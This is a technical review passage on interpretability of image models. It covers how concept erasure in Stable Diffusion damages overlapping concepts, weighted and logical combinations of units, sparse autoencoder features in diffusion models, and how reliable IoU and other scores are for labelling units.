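Tang and colleagues (2022) found that Stable Diffusion confuses similar things. Given a prompt for a giraffe and a zebra, it generated only one of them, and the attention maps of such pairs overlapped more than those of unrelated nouns. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured this kind of overlap in the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

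One study used the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name, and recorded the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network at denoising step 25 of 50. Averaging this output over all positions gave one vector per prompt. On a two-dimensional map of ten concepts, horses, ponies and donkeys lay close together, and castles lay far from the animals.

The map only illustrates the pattern. The overlap score is the share of a concept's vectors that have a related concept's vector within a set radius, which is the median distance between two of the concept's own vectors. A score of 0.8 for "horse" means 80% of the horse vectors have a vector for donkey, foal or a similar concept about as close as a typical other horse vector.

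They compared these scores with the damage done by 13 methods for erasing concepts. The last column below shows the results for STEREO, which removed its targets almost completely. Each figure is how often a classifier still recognised the related concepts when the prompt asked for them, as a percentage of the rate for the original model.

| Erased concept | Overlap | Related concepts include | Related concepts still recognised |
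|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador | 1.8 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda | 13.8 |
| Horse | 0.81 | donkey, foal, mare | 14.7 |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx | 27.6 |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel | 32.0 |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the targets while keeping related concepts above 80. One of them, TRUST, retrains only the neurons it associates with the target. When it erased horses, the activations for horse prompts moved by an average distance of 15.8, those for related concepts by 8.8 and those for unrelated concepts by 3.1. Retraining only these neurons evidently reduced the damage but also changed the activations for other concepts.

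But many of the related concepts are subtypes of the erased one. A labrador is a dog, so a method that removes all dogs has to remove labradors. "Mare" alone accounts for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap for "horse". The high scores for animals therefore partly reflect how many subtypes are on the list. Donkeys are a better test because they aren't horses, and STEREO ruined images of donkeys too.

Wang and colleagues also argue that some damage is unavoidable. Let κ be the overlap, ε the chance that the erased concept still appears, γ the average distance by which the other concepts' activations move, and L the most that a concept's chance of appearing can change per unit of distance. Under their assumptions,

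γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

At equal erasure strength, tripling the overlap triples the minimum disturbance. For STEREO, the actual disturbance also rose roughly in proportion to the overlap. The overlap for dogs is 3.3 times that for castles, and related activations moved 3.4 times as far (257.0 against 75.9).

The proof assumes that erasing horses must move every activation in the horse region, including those produced by a donkey prompt, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. An edited network could in principle treat two prompts differently even if their vectors are close at this layer, because it can also use the prompt text, the other layers and the position of each activation. Two vectors can also be close overall but differ sharply in a few channels, so the overlap does not rule out units that separate horses from donkeys.

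The effect was also weaker among five other targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car). Their overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, but recognition of related concepts, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. Overlap also depends on the step. For castles, it fell from 0.77 at step 10 to 0.27 at step 25, although the ranking of the concepts barely changed. A search for castle units at an early step would therefore probably find more units that also encode palaces and fortresses.

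Removing a word's influence does not remove its concept. When prompts left out the target's name but described its usual surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack, the original model still drew the target in 59% of pictures. The jockey prompt has no attention map for "horse" because it doesn't contain the word, so an account of how the model draws horses has to include other words and the units that respond to them.

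### The same tests on newer generators

The sets of layers and weights described above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are U-Net models from 2022. The transformers in these studies, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, date from 2024, and there is less evidence on them.

Li and colleagues' retraining removed 96.8% of the concepts from Stable Diffusion 3 and 93.2% from Flux, both transformers, compared with 76.8% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% from SDXL. But they report a comparison with random layers only for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the transformer results show that the procedure as a whole erases concepts, not that it finds the right layers.

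When Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, the concept was absent from 97.8% of pictures, but the score on ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 15.16, so the pictures hardly matched their captions any more. The adaptation may be at fault, since the method was designed for a U-Net. Another possible cause is that the weights it selects in a transformer serve many concepts at once. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that neurons in general serve many concepts and proposes sparse autoencoder features as a finer target.

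Methods that rely on fixed word vectors also need changing. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) had to replace one such method's layer search with an ablation. For 100 random captions, the researchers zeroed the keys and values in three neighbouring attention layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell. Layers 18 to 20 mattered most in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and layers 1 to 3 in Flux, so a layer's position in one transformer is evidently a poor guide to its role in another. Because the captions were random, the ablation identifies layers where text matters in general but does not locate any particular concept.

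The evidence on shared activations is similarly incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested one erasure method on three concepts in SDXL, and the damage to related concepts again rose with overlap. Castles had an overlap of 0.72 in SDXL but 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a score from one model can't be applied to another. In Flux, the overlap measure was useless because it was close to 1 even for unrelated concepts. Erasing dogs, cats or castles from Flux still cut recognition of related concepts to between 36 and 41, while recognition of unrelated ones stayed above 95.

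Flux's text encoder, T5, kept all five tested concepts apart from their neighbours, while a CLIP-type text encoder in SDXL mixed nine of ten with theirs. Since related concepts in Flux evidently still degrade together, at least some of the sharing probably arises in the network that generates the image.

Dravid and colleagues' method of matching units with recognition networks can identify single channels in a diffusion transformer, but it measures only correlation. Those channels could be tested the way Bau and colleagues tested tree units, by zeroing the ones matched to a concept at every step and counting how often the concept and its closest relatives appear in the finished images. Zeroing the same number of random channels in the same layers would provide a comparison.

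## From single units to combinations and learned features, 2018–2026

Dissection gives each unit one label, which works best if every concept has units of its own. But a concept may be spread over many units, and one unit may encode several concepts. In the earlier example, where two units carry t + b and t − b, only their sum isolates the tree signal. A researcher can search for such sums, or give a single unit a longer label, such as "tree or building". A more recent approach learns combinations from the activations alone and names them afterwards.

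### Weighted sums of units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that some concepts must share units, because a network usually needs far more concepts than a layer has units. AlexNet's conv5 layer, for instance, has 256 units, while the Broden dataset has 1,197 concepts.

To measure how much a combination improves on the best single unit, they learn one weight w_k per unit for each concept and predict the concept's mask as

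M(x; w) = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k]).

A_k(x) is the feature map of unit k for image x, and T_k is the threshold from *Network Dissection* that only the top 0.5% of activations exceed. The bracket is 1 where A_k(x) exceeds T_k and 0 elsewhere, and σ, also used in the SigLIP score, turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the mask when M is above ½, meaning the weighted sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "sheep" are 1.0 for a unit active on animal torsos, 0.5 for one active on wool and −1.2 for one active on brown areas. On a white sheep's torso, the first two units are active and the sum is 1.5, so the pixel is included. On a brown horse's torso, the first and third are active and the sum is −0.2, so the pixel is excluded.

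Fong and Vedaldi trained a weighted combination of units for each of the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines, and computed IoU on held-out images. In classifiers trained with labels, the combinations scored two to four times as high as the best single units. In AlexNets trained without labels, they scored five to six times as high, which suggests that those networks spread concepts over more units. The combination did at least as well as the best unit for 91.6% of concepts at conv1 and 75.7% at conv5. Most of the exceptions were either concepts with fewer than 100 training images, where the weights overfitted, or objects that cover less than 1% of the picture.

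Part of the gain probably comes from single-unit masks being small. Fong and Vedaldi note that the best unit's mask is often empty on images that contain the concept, because no activation reaches the threshold. Adding units enlarges the mask, even if they all encode the same thing. Choosing a threshold for each pair of unit and concept, as *GAN Dissection* does, could raise the single units' scores. The IoU also counts only images that contain the concept, so activity on other images doesn't lower the score of either kind of mask.

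At conv5, IoU peaked when combining about eight units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) accordingly includes a 16-unit version among its baselines, alongside the single unit and the full layer.

A single unit can also respond to several concepts. One conv5 unit is active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. At conv1, about 15% of units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts, but a good deal of sharing was unavoidable because there were 10.7 concepts for every unit in that layer.

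A unit's individual score is still a useful guide to its weight in a combination. At conv5, a unit's IoU correlated significantly with its learned weight for 82% of concepts, counting negative weights as zero. Bau and colleagues chose their 20 tree units by ranking units by IoU. If generators behave similarly, this ranking finds many of the units that a fitted sum would use.

### What fitted weights can learn instead

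A method that fits hundreds of weights can learn to detect something other than the intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained linear classifiers on ResNet-50 activations to tell whether an image contains a given object. Each classifier learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without. Across 148 objects, the classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on new images, compared with 50% for guessing.

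The researchers then collected images that a classifier had wrongly accepted, such as images without a horse that it had labeled "horse". They trained a second classifier to pick out these mistakes, so none of its training images contained the object. It still identified images with the object 74% of the time. The two classifiers' weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the weights for sinks and toilets. Much of the first classifier's accuracy evidently came from things that usually accompany the object.

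It is harder to fit a Net2Vec sum by relying on the field, because its mask has to cover the horse and leave the field out. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that taking location into account during training generally produces weights that match the concept better. But the weights can still reflect the detector's mistakes. If a segmentation network always includes the grass under a tree, the fitted sum will give weight to a grass unit.

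### Logical formulas for one unit

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) still label individual units, but look for more accurate labels by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. These operators correspond to the intersection, union and complement of the concepts' masks. For example, one unit's label is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Suppose that unit's mask covers 100 pixels. "Water" covers 400 pixels, 50 of them in the mask, so the IoU is 50/450, or 0.11. "River" covers another 100 pixels, 30 of them in the mask, so the IoU for "water OR river" is 80/520, or 0.15. If adding "NOT blue" then removes 200 labelled pixels, only 10 of them in the mask, the IoU rises to 70/330, or 0.21.

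Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 concepts. There are far too many formulas to try them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas use a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, joins each to every concept, and again keeps the ten best. With three ways of joining two parts, each step tries about 33,000 candidates. The search can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas that make it up never reach the top ten.

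The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one unit, the single word was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12, and one of ten reached 0.17. The longer formula listed baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, so "sports ground" is a better description of the unit.

The average rise is weaker evidence than this example. Formulas of up to ten concepts include all the single words, so the best formula must score at least as high as the best single word. Some improvement would appear even for a unit that was active at random. Scoring each formula on images that the search hadn't used would show how much of the gain is real. The share of labels that belonged to only one unit also rose, from 42% at length one to 97% at length three. Mu and Andreas see this as a sign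 of specialisation, but with so many formulas available, two units would rarely get the same one anyway.

They also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 40 were active on at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula seemed unrelated, although the images had something in common. One such formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", describes vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. A long formula can therefore mean that the dictionary has no word for a simple concept.

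A better test of a formula is to use it to edit a picture and see whether the network's answer changes. One unit, whose formula is "water that isn't blue", contributes strongly to the category "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the network's answer to "grotto". The same edit worked on several other networks. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but is also active on ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room", but this edit did not work on other networks. These are selected examples, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

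The formulas also describe only a unit's strongest activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into ranges and find a formula for each. La Rosa and Gilpin later combined this approach with open-vocabulary masks. All of this work used recognition networks, but the search requires only masks, so it could also run on a generator's feature maps and a segmentation network's labels.

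### Combinations of the generator's input numbers

One can also look for combinations among the random numbers that a GAN receives as input, before its first layer. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, studied a generator with 100 input numbers. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and used a separate classifier as the concept detector.

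They change one input number in m equal steps upwards and m steps downwards, and record the classifier's probability for a class after each step. Write S_k for the probability after k steps, with negative k for downward steps. Their measure, the averaged probability change ratio, is (after correcting a slip in the printed indices)

APCR = |Σ (S_k − S_(k−1))| / 2m + |Σ (S_(−k) − S_(−k+1))| / 2m,

where both sums run over k from 1 to m. The intermediate steps cancel, which leaves

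APCR = (|S_m − S_0| + |S_(−m) − S_0|) / 2m.

If the probability of "boot" starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after five steps up and 0.2 after five steps down, the result is (0.4 + 0.3)/10, or 0.07. Despite the paper's title, this measures the effect of an intervention, like the causal effects in *GAN Dissection*, rather than a correlation.

For each class, only a few of the 100 numbers had a large effect. Li and colleagues also looked for combinations of numbers by adjusting a weight for every number at once to maximise the change in the classifier's score, much as Bau and colleagues searched for causal sets of units. The two methods selected largely the same numbers, though agreement averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.4 to 1 across classes. In the published examples, changing five numbers together altered the picture more convincingly than changing one.

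An input number has no feature map, so this method can't show which part of a picture the number affects. The pictures are also very simple, each with one centred item. Single input numbers separated attributes poorly in StyleGAN2's face generator, so these results may not extend to more complex pictures.

### Learning features without a detector

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned vectors. Suppose again that the two units carry t + b and t − b, and that a grid position rarely has both a tree and a building. A tree of strength 3 gives the activations (3, 3), and a building of strength 3 gives (3, −3). If the autoencoder can use only one vector at each position, it needs vectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1) to rebuild both exactly. This limit lets it separate trees from buildings without labels.

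In the form that Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use, the activations x at one position become

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b))) and x̂ = W_dec s + b.

TopK keeps the k largest coefficients in s and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and the vector b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is the vector of one feature, and the matching coefficient in s is that feature's strength at that position. There are usually several times as many features as channels, because researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. To enforce sparsity, *CASL* (2026) instead penalizes the size of the coefficients, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so complicated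 positions can use more features than plain ones.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), including Bau, the first author of *GAN Dissection*, applied this to SDXL Turbo in *One-Step is Enough*. SDXL Turbo is a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four steps. They chose four of the network's 11 transformer blocks and recorded what each block added to the activations at every position of a 16-by-16 grid. Running 1.5 million prompts produced 384 million vectors per block. Their main autoencoders have 5,120 features, four times the number of channels, and use up to 160 at each position.

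The same encoder runs at every position, so each feature has a 16-by-16 map, which one can enlarge, threshold and compare with a mask, like a unit's feature map. Surkov and colleagues switch a feature on in part of the picture by adding a multiple of its vector at the chosen positions, and switch it off by subtracting that multiple. Unlike *GAN Dissection*, this method needs no segmentation network to find the features, but a person or a program still has to name them.

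Trying out features by hand suggested that one block mainly affects composition, another adds local details, and a third changes colour, texture and style. Features from the fourth block, in the middle of the network, had little effect. The features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step process and in the full SDXL model, although the autoencoders were trained only on single-step activations.

### Layout in the first step, style in the middle

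Few-step models reveal little about how features develop during denoising, so Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To name the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts. An image tagger proposed the objects in each picture, an open-vocabulary detector located them, and a segmentation network outlined them. A feature received an object's name if its thresholded map overlapped the object's mask with an IoU above 0.5. Each feature therefore gets a list of objects instead of one label. The IoU rule seems to apply to single pictures, so its cut-off isn't comparable with the 0.04 in *Network Dissection*, which is pooled over images.

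These lists can predict the layout of an unfinished picture. For each position, the procedure takes the most active features and averages word vectors for the objects on their lists. It then makes a mask for a word such as "church" from the positions whose average is close to that word's vector. On 5,000 new prompts, masks from the first step had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished picture, although the model's estimate of the picture at that step showed nothing recognisable.

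This is evidence of an early but rough layout. When Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on other pictures, marking the whole picture scored about 0.20. The masks were nearly as accurate by the middle step as at the end. The last masks for a church left out its doors and windows, which had apparently acquired their own features.

To test whether the features causally affect the image, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. They added the object's feature vectors inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. Doing this in the early steps of generation moved the objects as intended. In the middle steps, it distorted the picture or changed what was already there. For example, adding "book" to the upper left turned a teacup into a book but did not move the large book in the scene. Intervening in the last steps altered only small details.

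Adding a feature for a cartoon look in the early steps changed the composition but did not make the picture a cartoon. The same kind of intervention in the middle steps made the picture look like a cartoon and left the objects in place. A unit or feature that seems to have no effect may therefore have been changed at the wrong step.

The early interventions had to be strong. Tinaz and colleagues attribute this to routes around the edited layer. The U-Net's skip connections carry activations past it, and the model also makes a second prediction at each step without the prompt. Very strong edits can push activations far from their usual values, so their success doesn't prove that the model normally positions objects this way.

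Separate autoencoders also make it hard to follow one feature across steps, since feature 100 at one step has no connection with feature 100 at another. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains a single autoencoder across the blocks and steps of a U-Net. It reports that related concepts share features, that different features represent a concept in different blocks, and that styles are spread over several features. Even learned features therefore don't match concepts one to one. *CASL* addresses this by fitting a linear combination of features to each named concept, applying the weighted sums of Net2Vec to learned features instead of single units.

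### Units and learned features compared

The main advantage of a single unit is that it exists before anyone chooses a detector, so the researcher can select the unit that best matches the detector's masks but can't adjust it to match them better. Mu and Andreas add that a match between one unit and one concept is evidence that the layer separates that concept from others. They also acknowledge the main drawback, which is that scoring units one at a time can't find a concept spread over several units.

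Sparse autoencoder features avoid part of this trade-off. Like units, they don't depend on the detector, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations. But the number of features and the value of k affect which features appear, and the analysis misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Using 5,120 features instead of 1,280 channels also gives four times as many chances to match a concept by coincidence.

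The choice between single units and combinations also depends on the layer. Godfrey and colleagues showed that individual units are special only where a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. The block updates in SDXL Turbo are sums of layer outputs with no such function afterwards, so there is little reason to expect their individual channels to match concepts.

Surkov and colleagues instead compared their features with units inside the blocks, 51,200 per block. They generated two pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. A segmentation network marked the animal in each. They transferred the features most characteristic of the pig into the bunny's picture, then did the same with units. As a simpler alternative, they transferred the blocks' whole updates inside the marked areas, a technique called steering. They measured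 how much the bunny picture had changed, and used the CLIP score to measure how well the result fitted the pig prompt.

Across 296 examples in nine edit categories, features gave a better fit than units for the same amount of change in every category except object deletion, where the object often just moved elsewhere. Units also produced a useful range of edits, and steering was highly effective. As the researchers transferred more features, the results approached those of steering, which is expected if the features together rebuild most of the update.

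The test measures how well each method controls a picture, not how accurately a feature or unit locates a concept. La Rosa and Gilpin left sparse autoencoders out of their IoU comparison because they think autoencoders serve a different purpose. It is therefore unknown whether a learned feature for trees would outline trees better than the best single unit in the same generator.

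## How far the matching scores can be trusted, 2017–2026

Comparing learned features with single units by IoU would only be useful if IoU is a good measure of what a unit encodes. Freiesleben (2023) doubts this in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. On his definition, a unit represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it alters how the network handles that concept. He argues that Network Dissection gives weak evidence of the first condition and none of the second. Even its best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3, the cut-off of 0.04 comes with no justification, and as many as 37 units of one ResNet match "airplane".

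### How low a bar is 0.04?

The answer depends on the sizes of both masks. If the unit's mask covers a share a of the pixels and the concept covers a share c, the IoU cannot exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. Two unrelated masks score about

ac / (a + c − ac).

In the earlier tree example, these rules gave a maximum IoU of 0.10 for a 1% mask and a chance IoU of just under 0.05 for an 8% mask. An IoU of 0.05 could therefore be half the maximum for the smaller mask or roughly the chance score for the larger one.

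The table applies this to a unit whose mask covers 1% of the pixels, as in the 2020 work by Bau and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the mask that must lie on the concept for the unit to reach 0.04.

| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the mask on the concept at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.003 | 6% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 8% |
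| 5% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 42% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 81% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.010 | 100% |

Freiesleben is right about small concepts. Under this cut-off, a unit can count as a lamp unit even if more than 90% of its mask lies on other things. For a concept that fills a fifth of the picture, the same cut-off is very strict. The cut-off is always at least four times the chance level for masks of this size, so a unit that passes is usually related to its concept, though perhaps only loosely.

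Freiesleben also reads an IoU of 0.3 as a match of only 30%, which is too harsh because the score can be low mainly due to the mask's small size. If a mask covers 1% of the pixels and has an IoU of 0.3 with a concept that covers 3%, then 92% of the mask lies on the concept.

The original Network Dissection scores are harder to judge because they are computed only on images labelled for the concept's category. If half of the images are labelled for it, and all of a unit's strong activations fall in that half, a mask set at the top 0.5% of activations covers 1% of the scored pixels. Interpreting a published IoU therefore requires the areas of both the unit's mask and the concept, measured on the labelled images.

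The detector's own errors also limit the matching scores. Bau and colleagues report that their segmentation network has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, measured against human labels. A unit that matched the human outlines perfectly would therefore average only about 0.23 against that network's masks, so a score of 0.3 can be very good.

Freiesleben's other objection, that a match doesn't show a unit's function, is correct and is the reason for the ablation tests. But he also infers that removing all 37 airplane units would hardly affect airplane recognition, because removing single units lowered performance on the affected classes by an average of about 8%. That doesn't follow, since units that do the same job can replace one another until all are gone. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important of 512 units for each of 365 scene classes, accuracy on that class fell to an average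 of 53.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They chose those units by their effect rather than their IoU, so the experiment doesn't test the airplane units directly. Freiesleben calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction because it manipulates units and observes the result.

### The airplane unit

A unit with a low IoU can still detect its concept well, as an example in the 2020 paper shows. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matches airplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%. The network had been trained to classify scenes, without airplane labels. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a different dataset in which two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). They predicted an airplane whenever the highest value in the unit's feature map exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced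 accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images that the rule accepts and the share of other images that it rejects.

The two figures are compatible because airplanes are rare in the scene photographs. Only five of the 365 scene classes concern aviation. If airplanes filled 15% of those pictures and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.2% of all pixels. The unit's mask must cover 1% of all pixels whatever the unit encodes, so its IoU could not exceed about 0.2. At an IoU of 0.09, the mask would cover nearly half of the airplane area, with 90% of the mask lying elsewhere.

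The ImageNet result is good evidence that the unit's link with airplanes holds for new images, but weaker evidence that the unit encodes only airplanes. If the rule accepts 85.6% of airplanes and rejects 85.6% of everything else, then among 100,000 images spread evenly over the classes, it would accept 171 of the 200 airplanes and about 14,400 other images. Only about 1% of the accepted images would show an airplane. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because it gives the 200 airplanes as much weight as the 99,800 other images.

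### Two checks on eighteen scores

Researchers have used many scores besides IoU and balanced accuracy, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 of them into one framework, in which each score compares two lists with one entry per image, pixel or word. One list records how active the unit is, and the other records whether the concept is present.

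They treat a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Recall is the share of active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept on which the unit is active. Their example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Recall is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too general. Precision is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. IoU is 1 only for "pet", and is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

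Two general checks test whether a score falls when the labels get worse, as a sensible score should. The missing labels test starts with the correct labels for a unit and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random images until there are about twice as many as before. Scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a drop of more than 0.001 counts as a fall. To pass, a score has to fall for over 90% of units in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

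The first two columns below come from a constructed example with 10,000 images and a unit that is active on exactly the ten images that contain the concept. Every score starts at 1. The last two columns give the published results for real units, averaged over vision and language models.

| Score | Example, half the labels deleted | Example, labels doubled | Real units whose score fell, labels deleted | Real units whose score fell, labels added |
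|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Balanced accuracy over images with and without the label | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a random active image has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. It barely changes when ten wrong labels are spread over 9,990 inactive images. Accuracy barely changes in either test, because nearly all the images are inactive and lack the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to this imbalance. In their simulations, every score except recall passed the extra labels test when the concept appeared in more than 10% of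 the inputs.

Five of the 18 scores passed every test: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and AUPRC. F1 combines precision and recall and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision changes as recall increases.

The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% fails the missing labels test. If the unit were active on all large vehicles seen against the sky, and such vehicles were rare in images without airplanes, its balanced accuracy for "airplane" would hardly drop. Its IoU would fall, because activity on the other vehicles would enlarge the union. In this respect, the unit's IoU of 9.0% is more informative than its balanced accuracy.

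Human checks can miss labels that are too general. A rater who sees only the images that activate a unit most, and judges whether a label fits them, is measuring recall and has no reason to reject "furniture" for a sofa unit. The high acceptance rates for automatic labels, in classifiers and in the living-room generator, therefore can't rule out such labels. Correlation also fails the extra labels test if half of the sample is chosen from strongly activating images, as is often done to reduce labelling work.

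Ji and colleagues generate pictures from a label and count how often the pictures activate the unit. This measures precision, so it favours labels that are too specific. Their results still help to answer the criticism of the 0.04 cut-off. They count a response only if it would rank in the top 1% of the unit's responses to ordinary images, so an unrelated label should succeed about 1% of the time, far below the 45% for Network Dissection's labels. The 86% they report for their own method is harder to compare, because they discard labels with below-average rates and recompute the average. The rate was 73% before that step.

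Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each represent one class. They scored every unit against every label and measured how consistently the right pairs ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU at 0.81, while recall reached only 0.67. The researchers suggest that IoU does worse because it reduces activations to yes or no, and no single threshold rule suits every unit. The drawback of cosine similarity is that it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

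Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. The altered labels are random subsets and supersets of the correct ones, or broader classes in one follow-up test, so the checks don't show whether a score can distinguish a spider from its web. They also test only whether a better label scores higher than a worse one, so even if IoU passes, that doesn't show whether a score of 0.04 is high enough to name a unit.

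### How often the label changes

A unit's label depends on the images used to choose it. *Network Dissection* labels each unit with the best match among 1,197 concepts, and a slightly different set of photographs might produce a different label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) analysed this dependence using machine learning theory in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. Similar mathematics applies because dissection searches for a label that fits a given unit, much as training searches for a network that fits given labels.

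Their first guarantee limits the difference between a measured score and the score one would get from unlimited images. For IoU, let m be the number of images in which the concept is present or the unit is active, |C| the number of candidate concepts, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The error for every concept is then at most

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2m),

if m is at least that large for each concept. The true score of the winning label is at most 2r below that of the best label on the list.

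With 1,197 concepts, a 5% chance of failure and m = 3,400, the worst-case error r is about 0.04, as large as the cut-off. Reducing r to 0.01 requires raising m to about 54,000 images. Typical errors are smaller. The formula treats each image as one yes-or-no observation. Pixel scores provide more data, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so one can't simply count pixels in place of images.

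The guarantee covers only sampling error, and it assumes a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently from one source. In the simulations, plain accuracy had the smallest sampling error but failed both sanity checks, so a precisely measured score can still be a poor guide to the label. For a concept present in one of every 1,000 images, AUC had a much larger sampling error than IoU.

Yan and colleagues measure stability directly with the bootstrap. In each of 100 runs, they draw a new set of images from the original set with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all, and then label the unit. The table gives the average share of runs that agreed on the most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

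| Classifier | Network Dissection, runs with the most common label | CLIP-Dissect, runs with the most common label | Network Dissection, labels for 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect, labels for 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

On ResNet-50, about one run in five gave a different label from the usual one. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable there because it uses the concept's location. On ConvNeXt, Network Dissection's labels were mostly unstable. Godfrey and colleagues had found that individual units aren't special in ConvNeXt because no activation function acts on the layer's output. This might explain the instability, but the layer output in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has no activation function either, and the labels for ViT-B/16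 were the most stable.

A label can also be consistent across runs and still be wrong. A unit that is active over most of every outdoor picture might be labeled "sky" in all 100 runs, whatever it encodes. A switch between "sofa" and "ottoman" counts as a change, even though the two labels mean nearly the same thing.

Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead of one. They add labels, most frequent first, until the set covers a chosen number of runs, such as 95 of 100, and derive a lower limit on the probability that the set includes the right concept. This second guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some fixed margin, so "right" means "highest-scoring". If the list has no word for what the unit encodes, as with the letterbox bars in *GAN Dissection*, the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof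 also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative collection can bias every run. The set is still useful for showing that other concepts score nearly as high, but its stated probability is less certain than it looks.

### Classifying a concept without locating it

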